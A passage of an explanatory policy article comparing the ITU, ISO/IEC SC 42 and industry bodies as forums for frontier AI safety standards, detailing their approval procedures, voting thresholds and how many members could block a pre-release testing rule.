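# Which standards body sets safety rules for frontier AI, and why the choice matters

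## What is a safety standard for frontier AI, and who could write one?

A safety standard for frontier AI would be an agreed technical document on how developers should test and control the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. As of early December 2026, no international body has agreed one, though several are competing to do so. In November, governments decided that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, should advance AI standards, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. ISO and IEC, two other long-established organisations, have their own projects under way. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a new standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards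 body* (2026).

Other dangerous technologies have more developed safety standards than frontier AI. Car makers, for example, have ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an AI system is safe enough to use, contrasts this with a "lack of relevant standards in frontier AI safety".

### Standards, laws, treaties and company policies

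ISO and IEC define a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. HZN, Croatia's national standards body, reproduces a note to the definition that standards should rest on "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Frontier AI has few of those, which is much of the reason standards for it are difficult to write. Some scholars use the word "standard" more broadly, to cover rules from any expert body, including business groups. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, keeps to the narrow sense and calls the rest "standards-like documents".

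A law differs from a standard in that a legislature passes it and a court can punish a breach. A treaty binds the states that join it, and usually reaches companies only through national law. A company's own safety policy, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have, binds the company only as long as it chooses to keep the policy. A standard has no force by itself, but legislators can cite it in a statute and a customer can write it into a contract. In the European Union, a developer that follows certain standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC will be legally presumed to comply with the AI Act.

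Safety standards for frontier AI depend more on outside pressure than most famous standards did. A railway that picks its own track gauge cannot run its trains on other railways' lines, so railways have a selfish reason to agree on one. An AI developer has no similar reason to agree on tests for dangerous capabilities, because its model works just as well if it uses its own, and any harm falls on other people. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that companies usually need a push from regulators, customers or reputation before they adopt protective standards like these.

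### Four kinds of content

Vocabulary is the least contentious part of a standard. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines basic AI terms so that a regulator in one country and an engineer in another mean the same thing by them. Management-system requirements come next. They specify what an organisation must have in place, such as named responsibilities, a process for assessing risk, and records. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main example for AI, and some companies have begun to use it. An organisation can meet these requirements regardless of what its models can do.

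Test methods are more demanding because they prescribe a measurement. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers statistical measures of unwanted bias in AI systems, though it was not written with large language models in mind. Thresholds, the last type, attach a consequence to a measurement. For example, a threshold might bar a developer from releasing a model that scores above a set level.

Political disputes over standards are mostly about thresholds, because a threshold can keep a product off the market, whereas defining a term such as "model" doesn't lose anyone a sale. Whoever sets a threshold is deciding how much risk the public should bear and which companies, in which countries, lose months of revenue. Even a modest threshold can be accepted in one legal system and unlawful in another. American practice has a four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's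 may indicate discrimination. One expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed pointed out that a system built to a standard containing that rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain.

Older industries have nonetheless agreed on numerical risk limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) collects some of them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Each limit specifies how severe a harm is and how likely it may be. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit and manufacturers must meet it.

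AI developers mostly set their own limits. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a developer promises some extra precaution. These thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk. They describe what a model could help someone do, but not how likely anyone is to do it or how many people would be hurt. Companies also use different scales. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* describes how this variety has helped experimentation but made it hard to see the overall risk or compare developers' practices.

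### One rule in four versions

One possible rule is that a developer must test a model for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities before releasing it, and must hold it back if the result is above a stated level. Almost everyone in the field could agree to that. The disagreement starts when someone drafts the actual wording, as these invented versions show.

| Version | What the text would require |
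|---|---|
| Vague | The developer carries out appropriate tests for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, and does not release a model whose risks are unacceptable. |
| Deep | The developer runs a named set of tasks in laboratory troubleshooting and network intrusion. It gives the model the tools and computing budget that a determined user could obtain, makes a fixed number of attempts at each task, and treats a stated score, less a stated margin for error, as a fail. |
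| Weak | The developer runs the tests it already runs. The limit sits above anything now on sale, and the developer may release a model that exceeds it after recording its reasons. |
| Strict | Outside testers repeat the tests. The limit is low enough to catch some models that developers would otherwise release, and a model above it stays back, from the developer's own staff too, until fresh tests show that safeguards have brought it under. |

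Experts are now recommending something close to the vague version. A China-led group of companies, universities and foreign contributors produced the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. It calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Its summary doesn't specify which tests to use or what the thresholds should be.

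How detailed a safety standard is doesn't determine how strict it is. A standard can prescribe every detail of a test and still set a limit that no model will reach for years. One that forbids all unacceptable risk sounds strict but can give an inspector nothing to measure.

Safety standards can be compared by their stringency and technical depth. Stringency is how much a standard requires beyond what developers already do, so the same text can become less stringent as practice catches up. Technical depth is how precisely a standard specifies what to measure, how to measure it and what result counts as passing. A standard for shipping containers can specify all of this. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that formal standards can currently do the same for advanced AI, and expect a further layer of detailed specifications beneath them.

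The third yardstick, enforceability, is whether someone can check compliance and attach a consequence to failure. It depends partly on depth, since auditors can't check compliance with a word as vague as "appropriate", and partly on institutions outside the drafting committee's control. The World Internet Conference report graded 24 countries on public evidence up to August 2026. About two-thirds had reasonably stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. A little over 40% had them for independent verification, and roughly a fifth for mitigating risks and controlling deployment. The grades are the report's own and rest on what governments publish, but the gap between setting standards and enforcing them is wide enough to take seriously.

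### Where the methods run out

A committee writing the deep version today would have too few agreed methods for almost every clause. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues listed the unsettled problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They sorted the problems by cause: experts lack a consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to apply what people broadly agree on. They start from the premise that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address systems built for particular tasks.

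The first problem is the test itself. A tester may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have, and so miss what it can do. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also shift the score. Two competent laboratories could therefore test the same model and disagree, which is a problem for a rule that depends entirely on one score. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a lack of consensus. It is also uncertain what a score predicts. Real attacks involve unclear goals and environments that change as the attacker acts, and tests reproduce these conditions poorly. More realistic tests are slow and expensive, and in biology or cyber offence they can themselves be a security risk.

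Outside testing is a limited safeguard because testers may lack sufficient access to the model or independence from its developer. Testers who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, but developers fear that deeper access, to training data or the model's internal workings, could lead to theft and leaks. Researchers who studied early audits found that in many supposedly external ones, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of a bad result.

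The committee then has to set a level, which requires someone to turn a capability score into a risk by modelling how harm would come about. Nuclear engineers do this routinely, tracing accidents back to their causes and forward to their consequences, but the work is new for AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks a cyberattack into steps, estimates how it would go without AI, and uses test scores to judge how much AI changes each step. Researchers have applied it to nine cyber scenarios. For rare catastrophes there is almost no history to calibrate against, so estimates have to rely on expert judgement.

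Many developers assess how much risk a model adds to what already exists, instead of its absolute risk. Some compare the model with human performance, others with their own previous model or a competitor's current one, and the result depends on which they choose. If each release is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, total risk can rise a long way without any single model failing. This is a serious loophole for the biological and cyber rule, and a definition that looks harmless could create it.

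Developers also interpret the instruction to hold a model back differently. Under Meta's framework, crossing a threshold can block release or halt development, while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly use thresholds to require progressively stronger safeguards. If a developer may release a model once safeguards are in place, the standard must also specify how to test them. Safeguards have a poor record under attack, and one public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover testing errors and safeguard failures, but company frameworks often omit one. Ziosi and colleagues consider the principle of thresholds already accepted but unevenly applied, and a standards body could probably help soonest with this uneven application.

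The phrase "before release" needs careful definition, because developers often use their most advanced systems internally before the public sees them. Outsiders know little about how developers decide to do this, and a rule that takes effect only at public release would not cover that period.

A committee could still write something useful. But because the science is missing, a vague standard is by far the easiest to agree on, and anyone who wants a weak standard can make a respectable technical argument for one. How hard the other committee members push back depends on who they are.

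### The candidates

A forum is the body, with its membership and voting rules, in which people negotiate a standard. At the ITU, governments are the members and hold the votes, and 179 of them took part in its November conference (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works through national standards organisations across most industries. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does the same for electrical and electronic technology, and the two share an AI subcommittee, SC 42. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes its own standards, including one on algorithmic bias. The IETF is a group of engineers that develops many of the internet's protocols. CEN and CENELEC write standards for Europe, often starting from ISO and IEC texts.

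Newer bodies work more directly on AI models. The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government organisations involved in testing and standards, and an international network of such institutes has run joint tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, publishes guidance for developers, and the engineering consortium MLCommons builds benchmarks. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body whose stated purposes include safe AI. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

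In 2025, the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed already felt overwhelmed by the number of options. Having many bodies to choose from also invites forum shopping, which means taking a proposal to the body most likely to approve the version you want. A developer that preferred the weak version of the biological and cyber rule would look for a committee where its own engineers do the drafting, while a government that distrusted those engineers would prefer one where only governments vote.

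## How does the ITU make a standard?

Of the long-established candidates, only the ITU gives governments the votes. It was founded in 1865 and is now the UN's agency for digital technologies. It has 194 Member States and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Its legal basis is a treaty, the ITU Constitution.

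The organisation has three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector (ITU-R) manages the world's radio spectrum and satellite orbits. The Development Sector (ITU-D) helps countries, mostly poorer ones, extend and regulate their networks. The Standardization Sector (ITU-T) writes technical standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations. A standard for testing frontier AI would most likely come from this sector. ITU-T approved 412 new or revised Recommendations in 2024 and 272 in 2025, according to the ITU's *Report on the implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026).

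Governments direct this work through conferences. The highest, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years to set strategy and elect the leadership. Between these meetings, a Council of 48 Member States governs the organisation (ITU, 2026). Each Member State has one vote in elections. In Doha in November 2026, Member States elected the Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to a second term with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, 2026).

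ITU-T has its own conference, the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA). It too meets every four years, most recently in New Delhi in October 2024, according to the ITU's *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-24)*. The assembly sets up the expert committees, called study groups, and decides what each may work on. It also writes the procedural rules. Most of the rules that matter here are in the ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022).

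### From a topic to a draft

ITU-T has ten study groups, covering subjects such as future networks, security and multimedia. A study group can seek approval only for texts within its assigned topics, called "Questions". To open a new Question, the group needs consensus among the governments and companies present, and normally at least four members who commit to help, for example by supplying an editor or hosting a meeting. An advisory group then reviews the proposal. If the topic has policy or regulatory implications, the ITU also gives Member States two months to respond, and 70% of the replies must be favourable. Governments could therefore oppose a proposal on frontier AI before anyone had drafted the standard.

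The proposal would also have to fall within the ITU's field. ITU-T may study "technical, economic and policy issues" related to telecommunications and information technology, according to the ITU's *Resolutions and Recommendations* (2024). AI models are information technology in the ordinary sense, but testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has little to do with telephone networks. Governments disagree about how far into AI the ITU should go, and they fought over it in Doha.

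Companies can join as Sector Members for a fee that any frontier AI developer could afford. There are cheaper categories for universities and for Associates, which include small firms. In 2025 the ITU had 1,048 members in these categories and forecast just under CHF 17 million in contributions from them. That averages about CHF 16,000 each, though some pay far less and others nothing.

A Sector Member pays for the right to submit proposals, supply the experts who lead and edit the work, and argue its case in meetings. Its agreement counts towards consensus on new Questions and on which approval procedure a draft should follow. It cannot answer the formal consultations that the ITU reserves for governments, and it has no vote at a conference. So a company could write most of a Recommendation and still have no say in the final decision on it.

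Resolution 1 requires consensus at these early steps but sets no numerical threshold, which leaves much to the chair's judgement. The test at the approval stage is more precise, because the decision must be "unopposed" and the rules specify whose opposition counts.

### Two routes to approval

Purely technical texts follow the alternative approval process, set out in Recommendation A.8. According to the ITU (2024), the edition in force dates from January 2024 and did not change the process. The ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) includes the draft that governments later approved, which lists the steps.

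Once the study group agrees that a draft is mature enough, the secretariat opens a four-week "last call", during which any Member State or Sector Member can comment. If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. Otherwise, experts try to resolve the comments, and the revised text goes either to a three-week review or straight to a study group meeting. Any substantive comment during that review also sends the text to a meeting.

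At that meeting, the ITU first seeks a decision that no member, whether company or government, opposes. If that fails, the draft passes unless two or more of the Member States present oppose it after consulting the Sector Members in the room. A single government therefore cannot block a technical standard, and companies can block one only by persuading two governments to oppose it.

A single Member State present can also stop the meeting from approving the draft by declaring that the text has policy or regulatory implications, or that there is doubt about it. The draft must then either switch to the other route or go back to the start of this one.

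That other route, the traditional approval process in Resolution 1, is for texts with policy or regulatory implications. Once a study group has judged a draft mature, the secretariat must give at least three months' notice that the next meeting may approve it. The text must be available in the ITU's official languages at least a month before the meeting. Meanwhile, the secretariat asks Member States whether the study group may consider the draft for approval. At least 70% of those that reply must agree, counting only explicit answers for or against. If no government replies, the draft goes ahead.

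The Member States' delegations then meet, and they can approve the text only if none of them opposes it. Instead of opposing it, a delegation that dislikes the text can abstain, in which case it is treated as absent, or have its reservations noted in the published Recommendation. It can also ask for more time, which gives its government four weeks from the end of the meeting to lodge formal opposition.

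Turnout in the consultations can be very low. Recommendation A.8 itself went through the traditional process, and an ITU meeting report (2024) lists eleven Member States, apparently those that had replied, among them Canada, China, France and Myanmar. If only eleven of more than 190 governments replied, any four of them could have halted the draft at that stage.

| Stage | Whose opposition counts | What stops the draft |
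|---|---|---|
| Alternative process, last call | Member States and Sector Members | One substantive comment prevents automatic approval |
| Alternative process, meeting | Member States present | Two opposing; one can divert the draft by declaring policy implications |
| Traditional process, consultation | Member States that reply | More than 30% of replies against |
| Traditional process, meeting | Member States present | One opposing |
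| WTSA, if it votes | Member States voting | No majority in favour |

A Recommendation has the same status however it is approved. The rules look unlikely to change for a while. At the 2024 assembly, European governments proposed keeping Resolution 1 unchanged (CEPT, *Proposed retention of Resolution 1*, 2024), while a group of mostly post-Soviet states wanted to update it after procedural discussions in the study groups (RCC, *Proposed modifications of Resolution 1*, 2024). The ITU's *WTSA Resolutions, Opinions and Actions* still lists the 2022 text, and the ITU has scheduled the next revision for 2028, as a low priority.

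### How many governments could stop a pre-release testing rule?

Suppose a study group has drafted the biological and cyber rule from the previous section, which bars the release of any model that scores above a stated level. The group must first decide which route applies. A rule that keeps products off the market is regulatory in any ordinary sense. Resolution 1's examples of policy or regulatory matters, such as tariffs and numbering plans, date from the telephone age and don't include AI, but they are only examples. Doubt about a text's scope is also enough to bring in the traditional process.

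Supporters could still try to have the rule treated as technical. If the study group can't agree on which process to use, the ITU lets Member States vote, so a majority could choose the easier one. But one government could then prevent approval at the approval meeting by declaring that the rule had policy implications. The rule would very probably end up in the traditional process.

The consultation comes first, and the number of governments needed to block the rule at this stage depends on how many reply. Thirteen opponents would be enough if 40 governments replied, but it would take 59 if all 194 Member States did. A controversial rule on AI would surely draw more replies than a revision of A.8 did, so blocking it in the consultation would take a sizeable group of opponents.

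At the meeting, any one country can block the rule by objecting, whether it is the United States, China or a country with no AI industry. A country that sends nobody cannot oppose the decision or use the four-week extension, which a delegation has to request during the meeting. For smaller states, the power to block therefore depends on being able to afford to send a delegation. The ITU awarded 713 fellowships between 2022 and 2025 to help delegates from developing countries take part in ITU-T's work.

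If a government opposes a draft, the draft goes back, but the chair can put it forward again at a later meeting. The ITU asks the objecting government for its reasons and for changes that would make the text acceptable, which gives that government a lot of bargaining power. The most likely concession is to replace a number with a word like "appropriate", which every delegation can interpret to fit its own country's practice.

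If the study group still cannot agree, it can refer the draft to WTSA, where a majority can decide. The assembly can approve, amend or reject a draft Recommendation, by vote if necessary. Under the ITU's general rules, a majority is more than half of the delegations present and voting. If as many governments voted as in the Secretary-General's election, 87 could adopt the rule over the objections of the other 86. But the next assembly is not due until 2028. A standard adopted there against the votes of the United States or China would also be voluntary, and the home government of many of the leading developers would have just rejected it.

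Supporters might do better to split the rule into two documents. One would describe the test: the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model gets and the margin for error. The other would set the level at which developers must hold a model back. The first could reasonably be called technical, and under the alternative process two governments would have to vote against it to block it. It could also be approved faster, because an uncontested technical text can become a Recommendation about a month after the last call begins. The traditional process requires at least three months' notice of the meeting alone. Under either process, the ITU discourages changes to a newly approved text for about two years, unless they add to what members agreed or correct a significant error.

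### Is it really "one state, one vote"?

People often describe the ITU this way, and the description is accurate for its conferences. It explains the elections and why a large bloc of developing countries carries weight when the Plenipotentiary Conference decides what the ITU should work on. Even there, governments often prefer to negotiate until nobody insists on a vote. The ITU headlined the conference's closing release, in its *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*, with the news that governments had reached "consensus" on AI, along with digital resilience and communications on the Moon.

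The phrase is misleading for Recommendations. In a study group, one determined government can block a regulatory text even if a hundred others support it, so a state's opposition counts for more than a vote and its support for much less. The risk that a majority of governments would impose strict AI rules through the ITU lies mainly in WTSA and treaty conferences. In the study groups, the greater risk is that governments agree on nothing, or only on something vague.

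This equality also applies only among governments. Each state's vote counts the same, regardless of its population, its share of world computing power or the number of frontier developers on its territory. A government that hosts no frontier developers can therefore block a standard as easily as one that hosts several, and it has much less to lose by doing so.

### Recommendations and treaties

Some ITU texts do bind governments. The Constitution and the Convention are treaties, and the Convention covers how the organisation runs. Two sets of regulations also have treaty force. The Radio Regulations govern the use of spectrum and satellite orbits, and the International Telecommunication Regulations contain general principles for international telecom services. Governments revise the Radio Regulations at World Radiocommunication Conferences, most recently in Dubai in 2023. They tried to revise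 the International Telecommunication Regulations in 2012, also in Dubai, and split over the result.

A Recommendation ranks well below these. Under Resolution 1 it "may provide guidance" or describe a preferred way of doing something. If ITU-T adopted the pre-release rule, no developer would have to follow it unless a national law or a contract required it. Trade law might still give governments a reason to base their own rules on it. A treaty could also refer to it, as the Telecommunication Regulations already do with some Recommendations.

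Many ITU-T Recommendations work well without legal force, because networks that ignore them can't connect to the others. The ITU also has some power over telephone numbering. It assigns certain international numbers directly to operators, requires them to certify every year that they still meet the conditions, and has begun to take back numbers from holders that fail to comply. It controls nothing comparable that an AI developer needs. The ITU secretariat has drafted a concept for an "ITU Mark" for products that conform to its standards, but a mark is useful only if buyers or regulators ask for it.

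### What the ITU has written on AI

In March 2026 the Secretary-General told the Council that the ITU had over 470 AI standards and related publications "in development or published" (ITU, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, 2026). The figure combines finished and unfinished work, and includes documents that are not standards. According to a companion report from the same month, ITU-T had published some 200 AI standards as of January 2026 and had another 200 under development. The total of over 470 seems to have been static for a while, as the ITU (2025) had given the same figure four months earlier.

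Most of this work applies AI to areas the ITU already covers. Study groups have written or are writing standards for AI that manages telephone networks, predicts the quality of a call or helps to run a city. The multimedia group alone lists more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. It worked with ISO and IEC to develop JPEG AI, which uses machine learning to compress images. ITU-R has looked at AI for monitoring the radio spectrum and making broadcast programmes.

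A smaller part deals with the behaviour or effects of AI systems themselves. One study group has a new standard for assessing AI's environmental impact, and another has one on methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning. A third is developing a way to benchmark generative AI, though only for use in telecoms. The ITU has also published papers with ISO and IEC on standards for detecting deepfakes.

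None of the work that the Secretary-General listed concerns the safety of frontier models in the sense used here. The list includes no test for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, no threshold for release, and no method for checking a developer's safeguards. The closest item is in Study Group 17, which handles security and is working on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. These standards cover security threats, frameworks for trust and ways to establish an agent's identity. Identity is a natural subject for the ITU, which has spent decades deciding how networks identify telephones. Establishing an agent's identity would help an investigator trace one that had attacked a computer system, but it would not show beforehand whether the underlying model was capable of the attack.

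The ITU's best-known AI activity, AI for Good, is mainly a programme of events, training and competitions. The ITU has run it since 2017, now with more than 50 UN partners, to promote AI in areas such as health, farming and disaster warning. Its summit in Geneva and a sister event drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries in July 2026. This turnout shows that the ITU can bring governments and companies together, including governments that AI developers would be unlikely to invite. Attendance is not evidence that the ITU knows how to evaluate models, and the summit does not approve standards. The 2025 summit did launch a shared database of AI standards, which the ITU, ISO and IEC had developed with several partners. By March 2026 the database listed more than 800 standards and technical publications.

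At the July summit, the ITU announced a focus group on agentic AI, which is to develop frameworks for trusted digital identity and for keeping agents' behaviour trustworthy and accountable throughout their lifecycle. The second task could plausibly extend to testing before release. But focus groups do preparatory work and cannot issue Recommendations. An earlier one, on AI for health, ran for five years and produced 36 documents. If the new group proposed a release test, a study group would still have to take it up and put it through one of the two approval routes.

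## How do ISO and IEC make a standard, and what are they writing on frontier AI?

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations based in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, and unlike the ITU, they were not established by treaty. They share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, in which 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025). One of its subcommittees, SC 42, handles AI and first met in April 2018. SC 42's remit is standardisation "in the area of Artificial Intelligence", so a test for frontier models would clearly fall within it, whereas governments can dispute whether such a test falls within the ITU's remit.

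Each country has one vote in SC 42, as each government has at an ITU conference. Where a country has one organisation in ISO and another in IEC, the two send a single delegation and cast a single vote. SC 42 and the ITU differ in who casts a country's vote and who writes the text.

### Who casts a country's vote

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, holds the American vote. ANSI accredits other organisations to write standards rather than writing them itself. It relies on national groups called mirror committees to follow the work of international committees and develop American positions. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) runs the mirror committee for JTC 1, according to ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025). Federal agencies can join mirror committees alongside companies and universities.

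Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN are private as well, but closer to the state. BSI is a company with a royal charter, and the British government recognises it as the national standards body under a formal agreement. DIN is a registered association that has had a similar contract with the German government since 1975. Unlike ANSI, both run the committees that draft their countries' national standards.

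The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is part of the government. More than 400 people from government, industry and academia attended a three-day meeting of its AI mirror committee in December 2025. A senior official from the industry ministry gave a keynote speech, according to *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025* by SESEC, a European project that reports on Chinese standardisation. Managers from CESI, a standards institute under the same ministry, presented the committee's priorities for 2026 (SESEC, *SAC/SC42 2nd Standards Week 2025*, 2026). The committee's priorities in July 2025 had included benchmarks for evaluating large models.

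Some governments therefore have much more control than others over their country's vote in SC 42. The Chinese government can decide China's vote there much as it does at the ITU. An American administration that wanted to stop the biological and cyber rule could object through its own delegation at an ITU meeting, but in SC 42 it would have to persuade a mirror committee on which the developers may also have seats. If it failed, ANSI could vote for the rule anyway.

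### From a company to a working group

Working groups draft the text, and an engineer at an AI company usually joins one through the national mirror committee. The company joins the committee, the committee nominates the engineer, and the national body appoints and registers them as an expert. The joint ISO/IEC rulebook, *Directives, Part 1* (2026), allows only registered experts to take part, apart from guests, who may attend up to two meetings. Experts act "in a personal capacity" and not as representatives of their country, though their employers usually pay for their time. SC 42 has more than 800 experts, according to its *Business Plan 2025*. About 250 people attend a typical plenary meeting, half of them online.

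The mirror committee also decides how the country will vote. A company can therefore have one employee helping to write a draft and another on the committee that decides the country's vote on it. Companies can also write drafts at the ITU, but only governments answer its formal consultations.

International organisations can take part without going through a national body. Those with "Category A" liaison status may propose new work and appoint experts, but they can't vote. ISO's published list of SC 42 liaisons includes the ITU, the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. It also includes MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. The Frontier Model Forum is not on the list, so its members have to work through mirror committees or a listed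 organisation.

ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, chairs the subcommittee until the end of 2027. In November 2024, its working groups' convenors came from countries including Canada, Ireland, Japan, China and the United States (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). All of them must set aside their national positions. The chair has no vote but still has real influence, because the chair judges whether members have reached consensus and chooses what happens to a draft after a ballot.

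### From proposal to published standard

The current rules took effect on 5 October 2026. Until then, ISO, IEC and JTC 1 each had a supplement with procedures of its own, which a single edition of the Directives has now replaced, as ISO (2026) had announced in May. A project in SC 42 goes through these stages:

| Stage | Who decides | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | P-members, in a ballot of 12 weeks (sometimes 8) | Two-thirds of votes in favour, and at least five P-members that commit experts |
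| Working draft | The working group | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | The chair, after 8 to 16 weeks of comments | Consensus among P-members; in case of doubt, two-thirds of their votes can be enough |
| Draft International Standard | All national bodies, in a 12-week ballot | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies, in a 6-week ballot | The same two tests |
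| Publication | The ISO and IEC offices, within 6 weeks | No vote |

Any national body could propose the biological and cyber rule. P-members that voted against it would have to explain why in writing for their votes to count. If the proposal passed, a working group would draft the text. Later additions that widened its scope or changed it substantially would need approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, so supporters could not easily propose a mild text on record-keeping and later turn it into a release threshold.

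ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but the Directives specify that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". A member that loses the argument can appeal. If the working group already agrees, the chair can skip the committee draft, and national bodies then first see the text formally when they vote on it.

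Both ballots on the draft standard exclude abstentions and negative votes that come without technical comments. The management board can settle disputes over whether a comment is technical. A national body that opposes release thresholds for commercial or diplomatic reasons therefore has to find a technical argument against the text for its vote to count. That would not be hard for frontier AI, because many of the test methods remain unsettled.

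If a draft standard passes and needs no technical changes, it goes to publication without a final ballot. A project that has not reached the final stage within 36 months lapses automatically, though the committee can get one extension of up to a year for an International Standard.

ISO and IEC have no separate route for texts with regulatory implications, so a rule that keeps models off the market needs the same majorities as a list of definitions. P-members also have a duty to vote. A P-member that misses a ballot and doesn't respond satisfactorily to a reminder within four weeks drops to observer status, although an abstention counts as taking part. A ballot in SC 42 is therefore unlikely to attract as few replies as the ITU's consultation on Recommendation A.8.

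For subjects that are still developing, a committee can publish a Technical Specification instead of an International Standard. It may contain requirements, and it may compete with other specifications on the same subject. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve it in a single eight-week ballot, and the one-quarter test does not apply. SC 42 uses Technical Specifications for much of its work on testing AI.

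### How many votes would block a draft?

In September 2025, SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members, which are observers with no duty to vote. The number of countries taking part had grown by about 15% in a year, but the total of 75 is still well under half the ITU's membership.

If all 49 P-members vote and none abstains, a draft standard needs 33 votes in favour to pass the two-thirds test, so 17 votes against would defeat it. The one-quarter test can be stricter. If nobody else votes, 13 votes against are more than a quarter of the total and enough to defeat the draft, so it needs 37 in favour.

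O-members and national bodies that don't belong to SC 42 can also vote on a draft standard, but their votes affect only the one-quarter test. Each extra vote in favour makes it harder for opponents to reach a quarter of the total. Once 64 or more national bodies vote, opponents can block the draft at least as easily through the two-thirds test as through the one-quarter test.

| Who votes | Votes against that would block the text |
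|---|---|
| Draft standard: all 49 P-members, nobody else | 13 |
| Draft standard: 39 P-members, with 10 abstaining and nobody else voting | 10 |
| Draft standard: all 49 P-members and all 26 O-members | 17 P-members, or any 19 voters |
| Technical Specification: all 49 P-members | 17 |

When SC 42 writes a draft jointly with another committee, only P-members of the committee in charge count towards the two-thirds test, according to a summary by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) of a 2026 ruling from ISO's management board.

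In all these cases, neither the United States nor China could stop the biological and cyber rule alone, whereas either could at an ITU study group meeting. Each would need at least a dozen allies if all the P-members voted. A region could block a draft more easily. The national bodies of the European Union's 27 member states could do so if enough of them were P-members and voted together. A government that disliked a rule could also be outvoted, and the standard would still have the same status as if everyone had agreed.

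A sizeable minority can stop a draft from becoming an International Standard without being able to stop its publication. Suppose 35 of the 49 P-members vote for a draft and 14 vote against it. The draft fails because 14 is more than a quarter of the votes. But the chair can choose to have the text reissued as a draft Technical Specification, which 35 votes would be more than enough to approve.

SC 42 seems to settle most matters by margins well clear of these thresholds. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) treats unanimity as the default and notes only the exceptions. However, those were decisions at a meeting, not ballots that had to meet a release threshold.

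### Fast-tracking a text from outside

A committee can also adopt a document that another organisation has already published. Until October 2026, committees did this mainly through two procedures, the fast-track procedure and a JTC 1 procedure for specifications from outside groups. The fast-track procedure led to contested ballots on office documents and Wi-Fi security. A single "adoption process" has replaced both procedures.

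A P-member, the committee's secretariat or a Category A liaison can propose the document, with the consent of the organisation that wrote it. P-members then have four weeks to vote on whether to start, which requires a two-thirds majority. If the chair agrees to go ahead, the text goes directly to the same 12-week ballot as a draft standard and must pass the same two tests. The formal periods, including publication, total about five months.

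An outside organisation can also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter". If two-thirds of the P-members voting agree, it may submit its own documents for two years, and this period can be extended by five years at a time. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could in principle apply once it had published something.

National bodies cannot negotiate the wording in this process. If their comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, or the document moves to the normal stages if its owner agreed to that at the outset. The owner keeps the copyright in its original version and may also handle later revisions. The procedure therefore suits a text that most countries already accept. If the text is disputed, the procedure gives its original authors a strong advantage, because everyone else can only accept or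 reject it.

### What does certification to ISO/IEC 42001 show?

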